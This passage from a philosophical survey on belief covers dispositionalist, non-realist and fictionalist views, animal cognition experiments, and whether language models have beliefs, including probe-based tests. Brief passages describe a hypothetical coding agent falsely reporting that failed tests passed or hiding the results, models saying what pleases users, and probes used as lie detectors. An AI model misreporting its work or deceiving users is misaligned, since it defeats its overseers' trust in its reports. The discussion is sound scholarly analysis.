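The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel also identifies belief with a pattern, but his includes how things feel to the believer. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), he says that believing there is beer in the fridge involves being disposed to go there if one wants a beer, to feel surprised if there is none, and to draw the obvious conclusions. Anyone with enough of these dispositions has the belief, whatever is going on in her brain.

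Earlier dispositionalists mostly considered outward behaviour, but beliefs don't always show in what people do. Someone who believes it is raining may not take an umbrella if she enjoys getting wet. A Muscovite in 1937 who believed that Stalin's purges were wrong would have been unwise to show it. Schwitzgebel can include the Muscovite's tendency to disapprove silently among the dispositions that make up the belief, and he can mention people's desires when he describes what they are disposed to do. Because he explains belief partly in terms of other mental states, his theory doesn't help anyone who wants to reduce the mind to behaviour.

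Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, calls the wider view "superficialism". On this view, what someone believes depends entirely on surface facts, which include conscious experience and patterns of reasoning but not neurons or the basic organisation of the mind. He compares beliefs to character traits. Being an extravert is being disposed to act, think and feel as extraverts do. Something in an extravert's brain is responsible for these dispositions, but a person with the same dispositions and a very different brain would be just as extraverted.

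Schwitzgebel tests this with an imaginary alien who sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees and recoils in horror. It wouldn't buy a pair except as a joke, and it thinks less of anyone who wears them. Most people would say that it believes plaid dungarees are hideous, even if its insides are nothing like ours. If we insisted on calling its state "schmelief", we would soon want a third word for what the alien shares with human believers, and that would be the word we used most. This is a good argument about what we want from the everyday word "belief", but it is less persuasive about psychology, where scientists may have reasons to separate states that look alike from outside.

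Schwitzgebel also thinks that representationalists face awkward questions about which representation causes an action. When Sydney walks to the fridge, she might be using a representation that there is beer in the fridge, that there is beer in the fridge door, or that there is beer where her flatmate usually puts it. He calls this the "Problem of Causal Specification" in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023). A dispositionalist can say that Sydney believes all three without having to pick one as the cause.

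Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that such questions have answers, although we can't find them just by thinking about the example. Using a stored representation should normally take less time than working something out, so someone who has stored that there are eight planets should confirm this faster than she confirms that there are fewer than 127. Similarly, they argue that if a man slowly loses the ability to recall an old acquaintance's name, psychologists can test whether the name has gone from his memory or has only become harder to reach.

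### Do dispositions only restate the facts?

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's main objection is that dispositions don't explain what they are supposed to. For example, people sort cards slowly when told to pick out the "non-diamonds and non-hearts". A dispositionalist can say that believing one has this task involves being disposed to sort slowly. But this only restates the result, and a psychologist wants to know where the disposition comes from. Representationalists answer that the negative wording leads to a more complicated inner sentence, which takes longer to apply.

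Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum raise a similar problem about causes. A fragile glass breaks only when something hits it, and the cause is then the blow together with the structure of the glass. If a belief is a disposition, whatever underlies it must likewise produce its apparent effects. Neuroscientists have found no single kind of brain state shared by everyone with a given belief. If the underlying states are mental representations, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say, dispositionalists have accepted their theory. And if dispositionalists say that beliefs cause nothing, they can't explain reasoning, in which believing some things causes a person to believe others.

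They accept that traits can help explain behaviour. Knowing that someone is conscientious can help us understand why she has no credit card debt and predict that she won't tend to leave dirty dishes in the sink. But they think her beliefs, unlike her conscientiousness, are parts of her that interact with other parts to produce her behaviour.

Schwitzgebel doesn't object to research on what underlies belief, but he argues that it tells us how human beings believe rather than what belief is, just as a discovery about the brains of extraverts wouldn't change what extraversion is. Personality psychology is a science even though it mostly doesn't study underlying mechanisms. He also denies that "because" always introduces an inner cause. We can say that a glass broke because it was fragile, or that a curve gets steeper because its equation is exponential.

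This reply partly works for the smoker. "She craved less because she believed it was nicotine" connects her craving with what she would say about the cigarette and how surprised she would be to learn the truth. It also suggests that she would have craved more if the researchers had told her something else. But it doesn't explain how hearing a word reduced her craving, which is what the researchers scanned her to find out. Schwitzgebel can leave that question to neuroscience. Her belief would then explain the change roughly as fragility explains why a glass broke, and the inner causes would be whatever makes her disposed to react as she does.

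If a single inner state turned out to cause the smoker's reduced craving, her answers and her plans, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would call that state her belief, and Schwitzgebel would call it the basis of her belief. For human smokers, it is hard to see what difference the choice would make. It would matter for the alien, which has the dispositions but lacks the state, and so would have the belief only on Schwitzgebel's view.

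### True reports of unreal beliefs

Krzysztof Posłajko goes further from realism in his book *Unreal Beliefs* (2024). He thinks that beliefs exist and many reports of them are true, but that beliefs are not real. Beliefs exist, in his sense, because people apply the word "believes" on the basis of what someone says and does, and plenty of people meet that standard. To be real, beliefs would also have to form a natural category, one whose members share more than the features used to classify them.

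Posłajko (2026), in *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, explains this by comparing valves with predators. All valves do the same job, but they are made in so many ways that they have little else in common. Predators share a way of life and many other features, so biologists can learn about some predators by studying others. Posłajko thinks beliefs are more like valves, or like heads of state. Some people really are heads of state, and diplomats need the category. But some heads of state are figureheads and others are near-dictators, and nobody expects to discover surprising laws about them.

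Posłajko borrows an example from the philosopher Crispin Wright. Two people believe that the sea is cold, but one refuses to bathe and the other plunges in because she likes cold water. So even a simple belief allows many kinds of behaviour. Posłajko accepts that inner states cause what people do, but he doubts that these states match the beliefs we attribute to one another.

The journal *Studia Semiotyczne* published a symposium on the book, with ten commentaries and Posłajko's reply. In it, Devin Curry and Tadeusz Zawidzki argue that beliefs could be a natural category of a social kind, like money. Zawidzki compares believing something to being a mother, a role that others expect a person to live up to. Those expectations would make believers more alike and easier to predict. Posłajko replies that the role of a believer comes with very few expectations. If someone believes that the sea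 is cold, we expect her to say so or nod when others do, but hardly anything more.

Piotr Kozak objects that rules of reasoning can change how people think, but only because people believe the rules are correct, which makes those beliefs causes. Posłajko has to deny that people ever improve their reasoning by deliberately adopting a rule. He suggests that we pick up habits of thought without intending to, and that other people's criticism gradually corrects these habits. He admits that this may be a serious drawback of his view.

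His case also relies on the claims that the burden of proof is on the realist and that nobody has found surprising generalisations about beliefs. Psychofunctionalists think they have found some. If the dissonance experiments hold up, beliefs have something in common besides the behaviour we recognise them by, which makes them look rather more like predators.

According to Posłajko, it can be true that the smoker believed her cigarette contained nicotine, but not that this belief reduced her craving. He suggests that people keep using beliefs to show why an action was justified but stop using them to say what caused it. This works for Sydney, since the beer gave her a good reason to walk to the fridge. It doesn't work well for the smoker, because a fall in craving isn't something she did for a reason. If her belief neither caused the fall nor justified it, the belief doesn't help explain it.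 Posłajko could say that some other inner state responded to the word "nicotine", but that state would need to be sensitive to the word's meaning, which makes it look much like a belief.

### What are ordinary speakers committed to?

Posłajko also argues that ordinary people are wrong about beliefs. They attribute a belief to someone based on what she says and does, then assume that the belief is stored inside her and causes her behaviour. His main evidence is the way people talk. Egan had pointed out that "because" seems to function the same way in "She quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health" as in "The fire started because the electrical system was overloaded".

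Several commentators dispute that common sense treats beliefs as inner causes. Kalis (2026), in *The Folk Are Doing Fine (But the Philosophers Are in Trouble)*, argues that people use causal words loosely, without any theory of what a cause is. Gilbert Ryle similarly argued that people who say honesty does this or that don't think honesty is a thing, and would happily accept a more careful wording. Kalis suspects that the idea of beliefs as inner causes comes mainly from philosophers and psychologists, who then mistake it for common sense.

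She adds evidence from anthropology. In some communities in the Moroccan High Atlas, people generally explain what someone does by his other behaviour or his appearance ("he is unshaven") rather than by what he believes. This shows that people can get on without mentioning beliefs very often, but not what they think beliefs are. Kalis mentions that some groups under political oppression, for example, avoid talking about inner lives to protect themselves from outsiders.

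In *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs*, Komorowska-Mach (2026) argues that people think behaviour has real inner causes, but don't think of those causes as separate beliefs. Similarly, when we say that branches break because it is windy, we mean that something real breaks them, but we don't imagine an object called "windiness". In her view, we understand another person's outlook as a whole, often without words, and divide it into beliefs only so that we can talk about it. She notes that nobody asks exactly how many beliefs a person has about something.

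Posłajko replies that the simplest reading treats "because" the same way in both of Egan's sentences, and that his critics need a good model for reading it differently. One critic had offered "7 is a prime number because it is divisible only by 1 and itself". Posłajko fairly objects that this is true by definition, whereas finding out why someone quit smoking takes investigation. His reply is less effective against Schwitzgebel's glass example, since it can also take investigation to find out whether a glass broke because it was fragile or because someone hit it with a hammer.

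He welcomes the anthropological evidence, because if people can predict one another without beliefs, the success of everyday prediction is no argument that beliefs are real. He speculates that the idea of inner causes passed from Western common sense into philosophy and psychology, not the other way round. He concedes that everyday practice is more complicated than he had allowed, but still thinks that part of it involves treating beliefs as causes.

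Asking people directly might settle more than examining their grammar. Researchers could describe someone who says and does everything a believer would, but whose brain contains nothing that corresponds to the belief, and ask people whether she has the belief. Schwitzgebel expects that the everyday concept of belief would incline people towards both answers.

Whether something in the smoker caused her craving to fall does not depend on what people assume. But those assumptions matter to eliminativists, who argue that folk psychology is false. If Kalis is right, even a proof that there are no such inner causes would show only that some philosophers are wrong, not that ordinary speakers are.

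### Belief as a useful story

Mental fictionalists also keep everyday talk about beliefs, but treat it as something like storytelling. Adam Toon compares it to a game of make-believe, and Tamás Demeter to metaphor. Parent (2024) recommends a third version in *Ontology After Folk Psychology; or, Why Eliminativists Should Be Mental Fictionalists*. "Santa Claus wears a red suit" seems true, although there is no Santa Claus, because we take it to mean that he wears one according to the folklore. Similarly, an eliminativist could say "Some actions are caused by beliefs" and mean that this is true according to folk psychology.

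Parent proposes this meaning for eliminativists who find talk of beliefs too useful to give up, and doesn't claim that people already use it. Eliminativists would use the new meaning only where they couldn't manage in practice without mentioning beliefs, and would otherwise keep the old meaning and say that there are no beliefs.

One objection is that folklore doesn't mention most individuals. Parent answers that folklore contains general principles, such as that the winner of a contest normally believes that she has won. Together with the facts about a particular contest, these principles imply what a particular person believes. The story may still leave some questions open, such as whether Miley wants to quit smoking but can't, or could quit but doesn't really want to. Parent thinks this may be an advantage, since there may be no fact about which is true of Miley.

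We can treat the smoker in the scanner similarly. According to folk psychology, people normally believe what a researcher tells them about a cigarette. A researcher told this smoker that hers contained nicotine, so in the story she believed it, and her craving fell as a result. Outside the story, only her brain and the nicotine caused the fall. The fictionalist can therefore use her belief to describe what happened and to predict how other smokers will react, but not to say what caused her craving to fall.

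This doesn't explain why the story succeeds. Astrologers also tell stories about people, but Dennett remarks that nobody has ever got rich by betting on those stories. A fictionalist could say that folk psychology does better because it follows a real pattern in how people behave. But then she agrees with Dennett about the smoker, and they differ only over whether to call the pattern a belief.

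## What do the rival theories say about animals and AI models?

The choice between these theories matters more for animals and AI models than for people, because animals and models do some of what human believers do without a human brain. A jay can find the food it hid last week but can't say where it thinks the food is. A chatbot can say that Paris is the capital of France without ever having had to find its way to the city.

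### Can a creature without language believe anything?

The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing a cat towards an oak tree. The cat swerves and climbs a nearby maple, but the dog misses this and stands barking up at the oak. Malcolm thought the dog obviously believes the cat went up the oak. Donald Davidson disagreed, and argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982) that creatures without language have no beliefs.

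Davidson worried about the content of the dog's beliefs. The oak may also be the oldest tree in sight, but nothing the dog does seems to show whether it believes that the cat went up the oldest tree. Davidson also thought that nobody can have a belief about a tree without many other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water. These points may show only that English sentences describe a dog's beliefs badly. Stich's son didn't know much physics either, but people were still somewhat inclined to say that he believed E = mc².

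Davidson's main argument is that a creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, and that it has this concept only if it has language. To support the first claim, he imagined believing that he had a coin in his pocket, emptying the pocket and being surprised to find no coin. He thought that this surprise involves recognising that his belief was false, and so requires an idea of the difference between what someone believes and what is true. To support the second, he argued that a person gets this idea only by communicating with someone else about objects they can both respond to.

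The first step is hard to accept. Someone who expects a shop to be open and finds it shut can correct her mistake by thinking only about the shop, not about her own belief. A brain can also detect a failed prediction without having any concept of a prediction. Davidson could say that this isn't real surprise, but he would then need another reason to think that belief requires real surprise.

### Jays and hidden worms

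In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson tested what scrub jays remember about food they have hidden. The birds prefer wax worms to peanuts when the worms are fresh. On each trial, a bird hid one food in a tray of sand, hid the other 120 hours later, and could search for both four hours after that. Some birds had learned that worms rot if left for 124 hours. For others, the researchers had always replaced old worms with fresh ones. In the tests, the researchers removed all the food and changed the sand, so the birds couldn't use smell to search.

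| Hidden 124 hours ago | Hidden 4 hours ago | Birds that had learned worms rot | Birds that had always found fresh worms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peanuts | Worms | Searched mostly for worms | Searched mostly for worms |
| Worms | Peanuts | Searched mostly for peanuts | Searched mostly for worms |

The birds seem to have remembered what they hid, where, and roughly how long ago. A 2003 experiment by Clayton, Dickinson and Kara Yu counts against the simpler explanation that they followed a rule such as "ignore worms if the memory of hiding them is faint". After the jays had hidden some crickets, the researchers gave them new information about how quickly crickets rot. When the jays came back to search, they reversed their earlier preference. They apparently combined an old memory with something they had learned since, much as Sydney would if she heard that someone had unplugged the fridge.

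Fodor would explain this by inner representations that interact, and Dennett by treating the jay as wanting fresh food and believing that its crickets have rotted. A psychofunctionalist would also want to know whether jays accept things before judging them and whether they have anything like cognitive dissonance, which the experiment doesn't show.

### False beliefs in apes

Davidson's second step predicts that no animal without language understands that others can be wrong. Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues tested this in 2016 by tracking the eye movements of chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans as they watched videos. In one video, a man sees someone in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks. While he is away, the costumed figure runs off, in some versions after moving to the other haystack. The man then returns to look for it. The figure is no longer in either haystack,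 so an ape that was only looking for it would have no reason to favour the haystack where the man last saw it.

Of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack as the man approached, 20 looked first at the one where he should have expected to find the figure. If the apes had been looking at random, a result this uneven would happen about one time in ten. In a second experiment, with a stone hidden in one of two boxes, 17 of 22 apes looked first at the correct box, which would happen by chance about one time in 60.

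The apes might only have learned that people search where they last saw something. To test this, in 2019 Kano and colleagues let apes examine a new kind of barrier. The barriers all looked opaque from a distance, but some apes found that they could see through theirs up close. All the apes then watched a man go behind such a barrier while someone moved an object and then took it away. Only apes that had found the barrier opaque tended to expect the man to search in the old place. The apes had never seen how people behave after hiding behind this barrier, so they seem to have used their own experience to work out what he could see.

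This is not conclusive, because apes might keep track of what others have seen without understanding that a belief can be false. Davidson could say that having the concept of belief requires that understanding. But the more the concept requires, the less plausible it is that every believer must have it.

### Do language models represent the world?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or part of a word, in large amounts of text, usually with further training to answer questions and follow instructions. Unlike Malcolm's dog, it is fluent in a language. Davidson would probably not have thought fluency enough for having beliefs, since he also required speakers to respond to a shared world.

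For a representationalist, a model believes that Paris is the capital of France only if it has an inner state with that content and uses it in the right way. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), take five conditions from the main philosophical theories of representation and argue that models meet all of them:

| Condition on the inner state | Some of their evidence |
|---|---|
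| It carries information about something. | Classifiers that saw only the inner activity of Othello-GPT, the network trained on board-game moves, misjudged just 1.7% of squares. |
| It affects what the system does. | Altering that activity changed Othello-GPT's moves. |
| It takes part in sensible reasoning. | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, answered questions by combining facts that it had stored separately. |
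| Its structure mirrors what it represents. | GPT-3, which had learned only from text, saw numerical codes for shades of red and could then work out codes for shades of blue. |
| A process of selection produced it. | Training keeps the changes to a network that improve its predictions. |

The evidence about reasoning is mixed. Some models that had learned that A is B failed to conclude that B is A, which is surprising if they represent A and B as the same. The selection condition is also open to dispute, because training rewards a model for predicting words rather than for being right about the world. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that some grasp of physics makes it easier to predict the next word of a physics textbook. Millière and Buckner report the further reply that later training often rewards factual accuracy.

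Another objection is that a model trained on text has never encountered the things it writes about. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compare it to a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. The octopus learns to imitate the islanders' messages, but when one of them describes a new catapult, it doesn't know what a catapult is. Goldstein and Levinstein aren't sure what such an octopus could represent. They point out that scientists use indirect effects to form hypotheses about things too small to see, and a capable reader might do the same with text. Many models now also process images, so the objection wouldn't apply to them.

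This is a fairly strong case that models represent some things. But a representation can be a goal, a supposition or a record of what someone else thinks, rather than a belief. A model writing a story about a flat Earth must in some sense represent the Earth as flat. To show that a model believes something, a representationalist has to show that it uses the representation as believers use theirs. Goldstein and Levinstein think it is much less clear that models do this.

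### Do models act on what they represent?

Beliefs are also supposed to guide action, and a system that only produces text might not be able to act. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a person who did everything through text could still have beliefs and desires. Coding agents, models connected to tools such as editors and web browsers, offer better evidence. They divide a large task into parts, write and test code, and try something else when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent changed a line because it thought the line contained the error.

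Goldstein and Levinstein still call the question open, because users set the agents' goals and because an agent's behaviour depends on several layers of training and instructions that may conflict. They add that agents start each session with no memory of the last, although this is no longer true of all agents. The point about users seems weak too, since an employee can want to finish a task that her manager gave her. It matters more whether the agent pursues a goal consistently when circumstances change.

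Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss agents that fit folk psychology better. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues created a simulated town called Smallville, where each resident combined a language model with a file of written memories. The program recorded each resident's observations in its file, selected important and relevant entries, and had the model use them to plan the resident's day. One resident began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the others, asked what they would like to do, and used their answers in its plans. A representationalist can identify its belief that a neighbour is coming with a sentence in the file, and a follower of Dennett can point out that its many conversations make little sense unless it wants a party.

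### Human belief and belief in general

AI models are least likely to have beliefs if psychofunctionalism is true. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that people acquire beliefs automatically and feel bad when evidence goes against them. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) thinks language models are unlikely to meet such conditions, because the conditions reflect quirks of human psychology.

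Shevlin doubts that this settles the matter. The light-sensitive cells in a human eye work differently from those in an insect's eye. A scientist who studies only vertebrates can treat the vertebrate mechanism as essential to vision, but one who studies animals in general needs a broader category. Similarly, human belief could be one kind of state and also belong to a wider kind that includes something in language models. The wider kind might include too much, however. Dennett was willing to say that a chess computer believes its queen is in danger, but Shevlin thinks a category that broad would explain little. He suggests that models are closer to people than to chess computers because their information covers almost every subject and they can combine it in new ways.

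This is a reasonable research proposal, but nobody has yet found the wider kind. A psychofunctionalist would ask which surprising generalisations hold for both people and models. If there are none, the wider category would be more like Posłajko's valves, which all do the same job but have little else in common.

### Belief without consciousness

Schwitzgebel includes conscious experience in the pattern that makes up a belief, so a model that feels nothing can be at most a borderline believer. A jay might do better than a model on this theory, if it is conscious, even though it can't answer a single question. But he expects people to keep wanting a short way to describe what AI systems will say and do. He therefore introduces "belief*", which has the same pattern except for the conscious part. A model believes* something if it

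- says so consistently when asked directly
- relies on it when it is relevant to other questions
- rarely denies it or claims not to know
- draws the obvious conclusions from it
- keeps to it unless it receives evidence against it.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, gave iron the atomic number 27, and then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27. He concluded that the models of the time didn't have a belief* about this, although they did seem to have one about the capital of France. The example involves one old model, but the method still works. It gives a separate answer for each proposition, so a model can believe* one thing and have no stable view about another.

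Robots make this way of talking harder to avoid. Suppose someone moves a patient's pills from a drawer while a nursing robot is out of the room. When the robot returns, it goes to the drawer, tells a visitor that the pills are there, and asks who moved them when it finds the drawer empty. Schwitzgebel expects people to say that the robot believed the pills were in the drawer, and soon to forget the asterisk. In time, "belief" may come to mean what "belief*" means now.

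### Quasi-belief

David Chalmers postpones the argument in a similar way. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes the systems people talk to as "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour can sensibly be interpreted as that of something that believes p. Dennett and Davidson offer roughly this as an account of belief itself, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term and takes no position on whether a quasi-belief is a genuine belief.

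The term "quasi-belief" makes some practical questions much easier to discuss. If a coding agent deletes a file, its developers need to know whether the agent took the file to be a spare copy. They can investigate this, and predict what the agent will do with other files, without first agreeing on a theory of belief. The term is useful only if nobody treats "it only has quasi-beliefs" as a finding that the system lacks real beliefs.

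Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that mostly turned people's statements into questions, could also count as having a quasi-desire to learn more about the person it is talking to. A modern model seems different in kind, and Congdon thinks philosophers will eventually have to say whether its beliefs are real. Chalmers could answer that this interpretation of ELIZA stops working after a few exchanges. But the objection shows that systems can easily qualify as having quasi-beliefs, so we learn little about how much a system has in common with a person from finding that it has them.

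### Two debunking arguments

Some people think we already know enough about language models to rule out their having beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two common arguments for this conclusion.

AI models fail on small variations of tasks they seem to have mastered, much like a student who does well on one teacher's arithmetic tests but only guesses on another's. Such a student probably memorised the answers. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a crash and the boy's surgeon says, "That boy is my son." The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Some models gave the same answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died in the crash.

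Grzankowski and colleagues reply that people make such mistakes too. Many people say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, even though they know it was Noah. Other failures have little to do with reasoning. For example, models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because they receive the word in a few chunks instead of letter by letter. The reply seems right about isolated mistakes, but a failure is stronger evidence against belief when it affects the very proposition the model is supposed to believe and no such explanation is available.

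The second argument is based on how models work or came about. It holds that a model "just" multiplies matrices, or "just" predicts the next word, so there is no need to mention beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this works only if the two explanations compete and the one without beliefs is better. Neurons firing also explain why Sydney walks to the fridge, but most people don't conclude that she has no beliefs. Critics must either accept the same conclusion about people or explain why machines are different. Predicting the next word can also be a reasoning task, as when the text is "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". A model predicts the next word whatever it writes, so describing it that way doesn't help us tell what it will get right.

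The argument is stronger when it concerns what models say about themselves. Human writing is full of reports of feelings, so a model trained on it would produce such reports whether or not it felt anything. Shevlin also describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop. Claude told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. This is not evidence that Claude had a blazer, and it is doubtful that Claude believed it had one.

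Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that people can cautiously attribute beliefs and desires to AI models, because some plausible theories set only modest conditions for having them. The group is more doubtful about attributing consciousness. It also counts people's readiness to attribute beliefs to models as some evidence about what "belief" means. That evidence is weak, because developers deliberately make chatbots seem human.

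### Role play and shifting answers

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Shanahan warned that words like "knows" and "believes" make these systems seem more human than they are. He and two colleagues later suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. An actor playing Macbeth doesn't believe he sees a dagger, and a model playing a helpful assistant might likewise say what such an assistant would say without believing any of it.

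This is a good reason not to treat everything a model says as a report of its beliefs, but a weaker reason to conclude that it has none. As Shevlin points out, an actor has beliefs of his own, about the script and the audience, and they explain his performance. If nothing in a model is like an actor, role play doesn't explain why its performance is so coherent. An alternative is to compare the model to a parlour game in which several people add to a story and each sees only the last few words, so that nobody is responsible for the whole. Shevlin thinks this comparison fits early models better than recent ones, which stay in one character and take in new information as they go.

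A harder problem is that models' answers can shift with the wording of a question or with what came before it. Goldstein and Levinstein think this may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs, and they sketch two replies:

1. Each conversation could involve a different agent with its own beliefs. Chalmers holds a related view, on which the thing people talk to is tied to a particular thread of conversation. This would explain why answers differ between conversations, but not why they sometimes change within one.
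2. A model might have stable beliefs but say different things to please different people. This could be true in some cases, but someone who can call every inconsistency a lie can protect any claim about what a model believes. It needs support from evidence other than what the model says.

People's answers shift too, as Vezo people's answers about the dead did. But most of what people believe doesn't change when someone rephrases the question. Researchers can measure how far this is true of a given model, and the results will probably differ between models and between topics.

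### When is a model dishonest?

On the usual definition, a liar says something she believes to be false in order to make someone else believe it. If models have no beliefs, they can't lie in this sense, however much they mislead people. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that models can't plausibly have such intentions. On this view, a chatbot's answer can't be a false statement, although it may still lead a reader to believe something false.

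We can still distinguish a model that is mistaken from one that says the opposite of what it quasi-believes. Suppose a coding agent reports that all its tests passed when three failed. If it misread the results, it will probably build on the faulty code. If it instead quietly repairs the code or hides the results, it is acting as if the tests had failed, and its developers will want to respond differently. Shevlin thinks it is appropriate to call a model deceitful when such behaviour is stable across situations, but not on the basis of one odd conversation. Whether the model also deserves blame is a separate question, since blame may require more than belief and desire.

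### Can things go well or badly for a model?

Having beliefs isn't enough to make someone a subject of welfare, meaning someone whose life can go better or worse. On one popular theory, people's lives go well when they get what they want. Belief still matters to welfare on this theory because many accounts define belief and desire together, so a system that can't have one can't have the other. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that agents like those in Smallville have desires on most theories, and that welfare may not depend on consciousness. If so, the resident who planned the party would be worse off if nobody came, even if it felt nothing.

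Many people will take this as a reason to reject the theory of welfare. If the host has no conscious experience, it is hard to see who the failed party would harm. Anyone who thinks that welfare depends on feelings needs evidence about pleasure and pain. Shevlin argues that these are less likely than belief to occur in a machine, because they depend more on particular bodily and brain mechanisms. With a jay, though, we may doubt that it has beliefs and still have good reason to think that it can suffer.

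### Can an eliminativist deny belief only to machines?

An eliminativist holds that neither language models nor people have beliefs, so she can't use the absence of belief to explain how machines differ from people. She can still say that people, unlike models, are conscious, have bodies and depend on one another, and that these differences matter morally. Someone who favours kind dissolution can instead divide human belief into several narrower kinds of state and say that models have some of them and not others.

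Some arguments for eliminativism could even count more against human beliefs than against machine beliefs. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that people have no beliefs if human memory has no separate part for each proposition. Smallville stores each resident's memories as separate sentences in a file. A programmer can delete one sentence without changing the others, and can check which ones the program retrieved before a resident acted. Someone who denied that people have beliefs only because human memory lacks this structure would need another reason to deny that Smallville's residents have them.

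## How can one test whether an AI model has a belief?

Asking a language model what it believes is a poor test, because it may be playing a role or giving the answer the user wants. Researchers can encourage people to be honest by paying them for good forecasts. Under one standard rule, someone who announces a credence of x in a proposition receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If her real credence is 0.75, she can expect about 81 cents for announcing 0.75 but only 75 cents for announcing 1. Herrmann and Levinstein point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that a model can't receive the money and may not care about it.

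Researchers who have a model's weights can read and change every number inside it and restart it from exactly the same state as often as they like, which nobody can do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking for a model's beliefs in its internal activity.

### What a probe can show

A language model turns each word, or part of a word, into a long list of numbers, and recalculates the list in a series of steps called layers. A probe is a simple classifier trained to extract information from these numbers. To build one for truth, researchers feed the model hundreds of true and false sentences and record the numbers at the end of each sentence. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the sentence is true. Training adjusts the weights until the probe's outputs match the researchers' labels. The researchers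 then test the probe on new sentences. The probe receives only the numbers, not the sentences, so using it is a bit like guessing from a brain scan whether someone agrees with what she is hearing.

If the probe succeeds, the model's activity contains information that separates the true sentences from the false ones, but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

Nor does it show that the information is about truth. Researchers need sentences that they can label with confidence, and true sentences of this kind also tend to be easy to check online and widely believed. A probe could be responding to any of these properties. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", none of which contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, accuracy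 fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly what one would get by tossing a coin. Some training on other negated sentences didn't fix this. (They used an early model, LLaMA 30B, according to their summary *Still no lie detector for LLMs*.)

A later finding, which Friedman and Duede describe, suggests an explanation. Models seem to represent truth in two ways at once, one of which depends on whether the sentence contains a negation. Suppose one number in the model is +1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, and a second number is the same for affirmative sentences but has the opposite sign for negated ones. The two numbers are always equal on affirmative sentences, so a probe trained only on those can't tell them apart and may add them. The total is then 2 for a true affirmative sentence and −2 for a false one, but 0 for every negated sentence. The probe then fails on negated sentences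 even though the model has a good representation of truth.

### Four criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal representation "belief-like". A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | Example of passing | Example of failing |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy:** the representation is mostly right where the model ought to know the answer. | A probe classifies "Paris is the capital of France" as true and "Penguins can fly" as false. | The probe does no better than chance on "Penguins cannot fly" and similar sentences. |
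| **Coherence:** it fits together logically and doesn't depend on wording. | "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" get the same probability. | One of these sentences comes out as true and the other as false. |
| **Uniformity:** it works the same way for different subjects. | A probe trained on sentences about cities also works for plants. | A probe works for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities. |
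| **Use:** the model relies on it to produce its answers. | Researchers push the representation of "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", and the model now recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain. | They make the same change and the advice stays the same. |

Accuracy is required because true beliefs should help to explain why a model does well. Researchers can test coherence even when they don't know the answer. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities a model assigns to "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Coherence alone isn't enough, because the sentences that would be true in some other possible world are also coherent.

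Uniformity is the most doubtful of the four criteria for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they include it partly because it is useful to researchers, who want to train a probe on familiar subjects and then apply it to unfamiliar ones. They accept that a model that tracked truth differently for numbers and for cities would still have beliefs in some sense. Use is closest to the ordinary idea of belief, but it is hard to test without knowing what the model is trying to do, because more accurate beliefs would help a model either inform people or mislead them, depending on whether it was honest.

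Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the criteria to several models. They looked at the models' overall activity and also at single attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. They found:

- **Accuracy:** strong in large models.
- **Coherence:** moderate across the models.
- **Uniformity:** good when the training data were varied, with truth represented consistently across subjects.
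- **Use:** good, since pushing a model's activity along the direction a probe had found reliably changed what the model went on to do.

The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional attitudes on some standard theories, such as a minimal form of functionalism. The result for use is the most important because it shows more than the presence of information. The result for uniformity is less impressive than it sounds, since someone who looks for a pattern that fits many subjects is more likely to find one. The results are weakest for coherence, which is a serious problem because someone who believes something normally still believes it when it is rephrased.

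All of this concerns factual claims, and a model that has read most of the internet will usually be right about which ones are true. To separate what a model takes to be true from what is true, researchers need cases where the model is wrong, which they can create.

### Planting false facts

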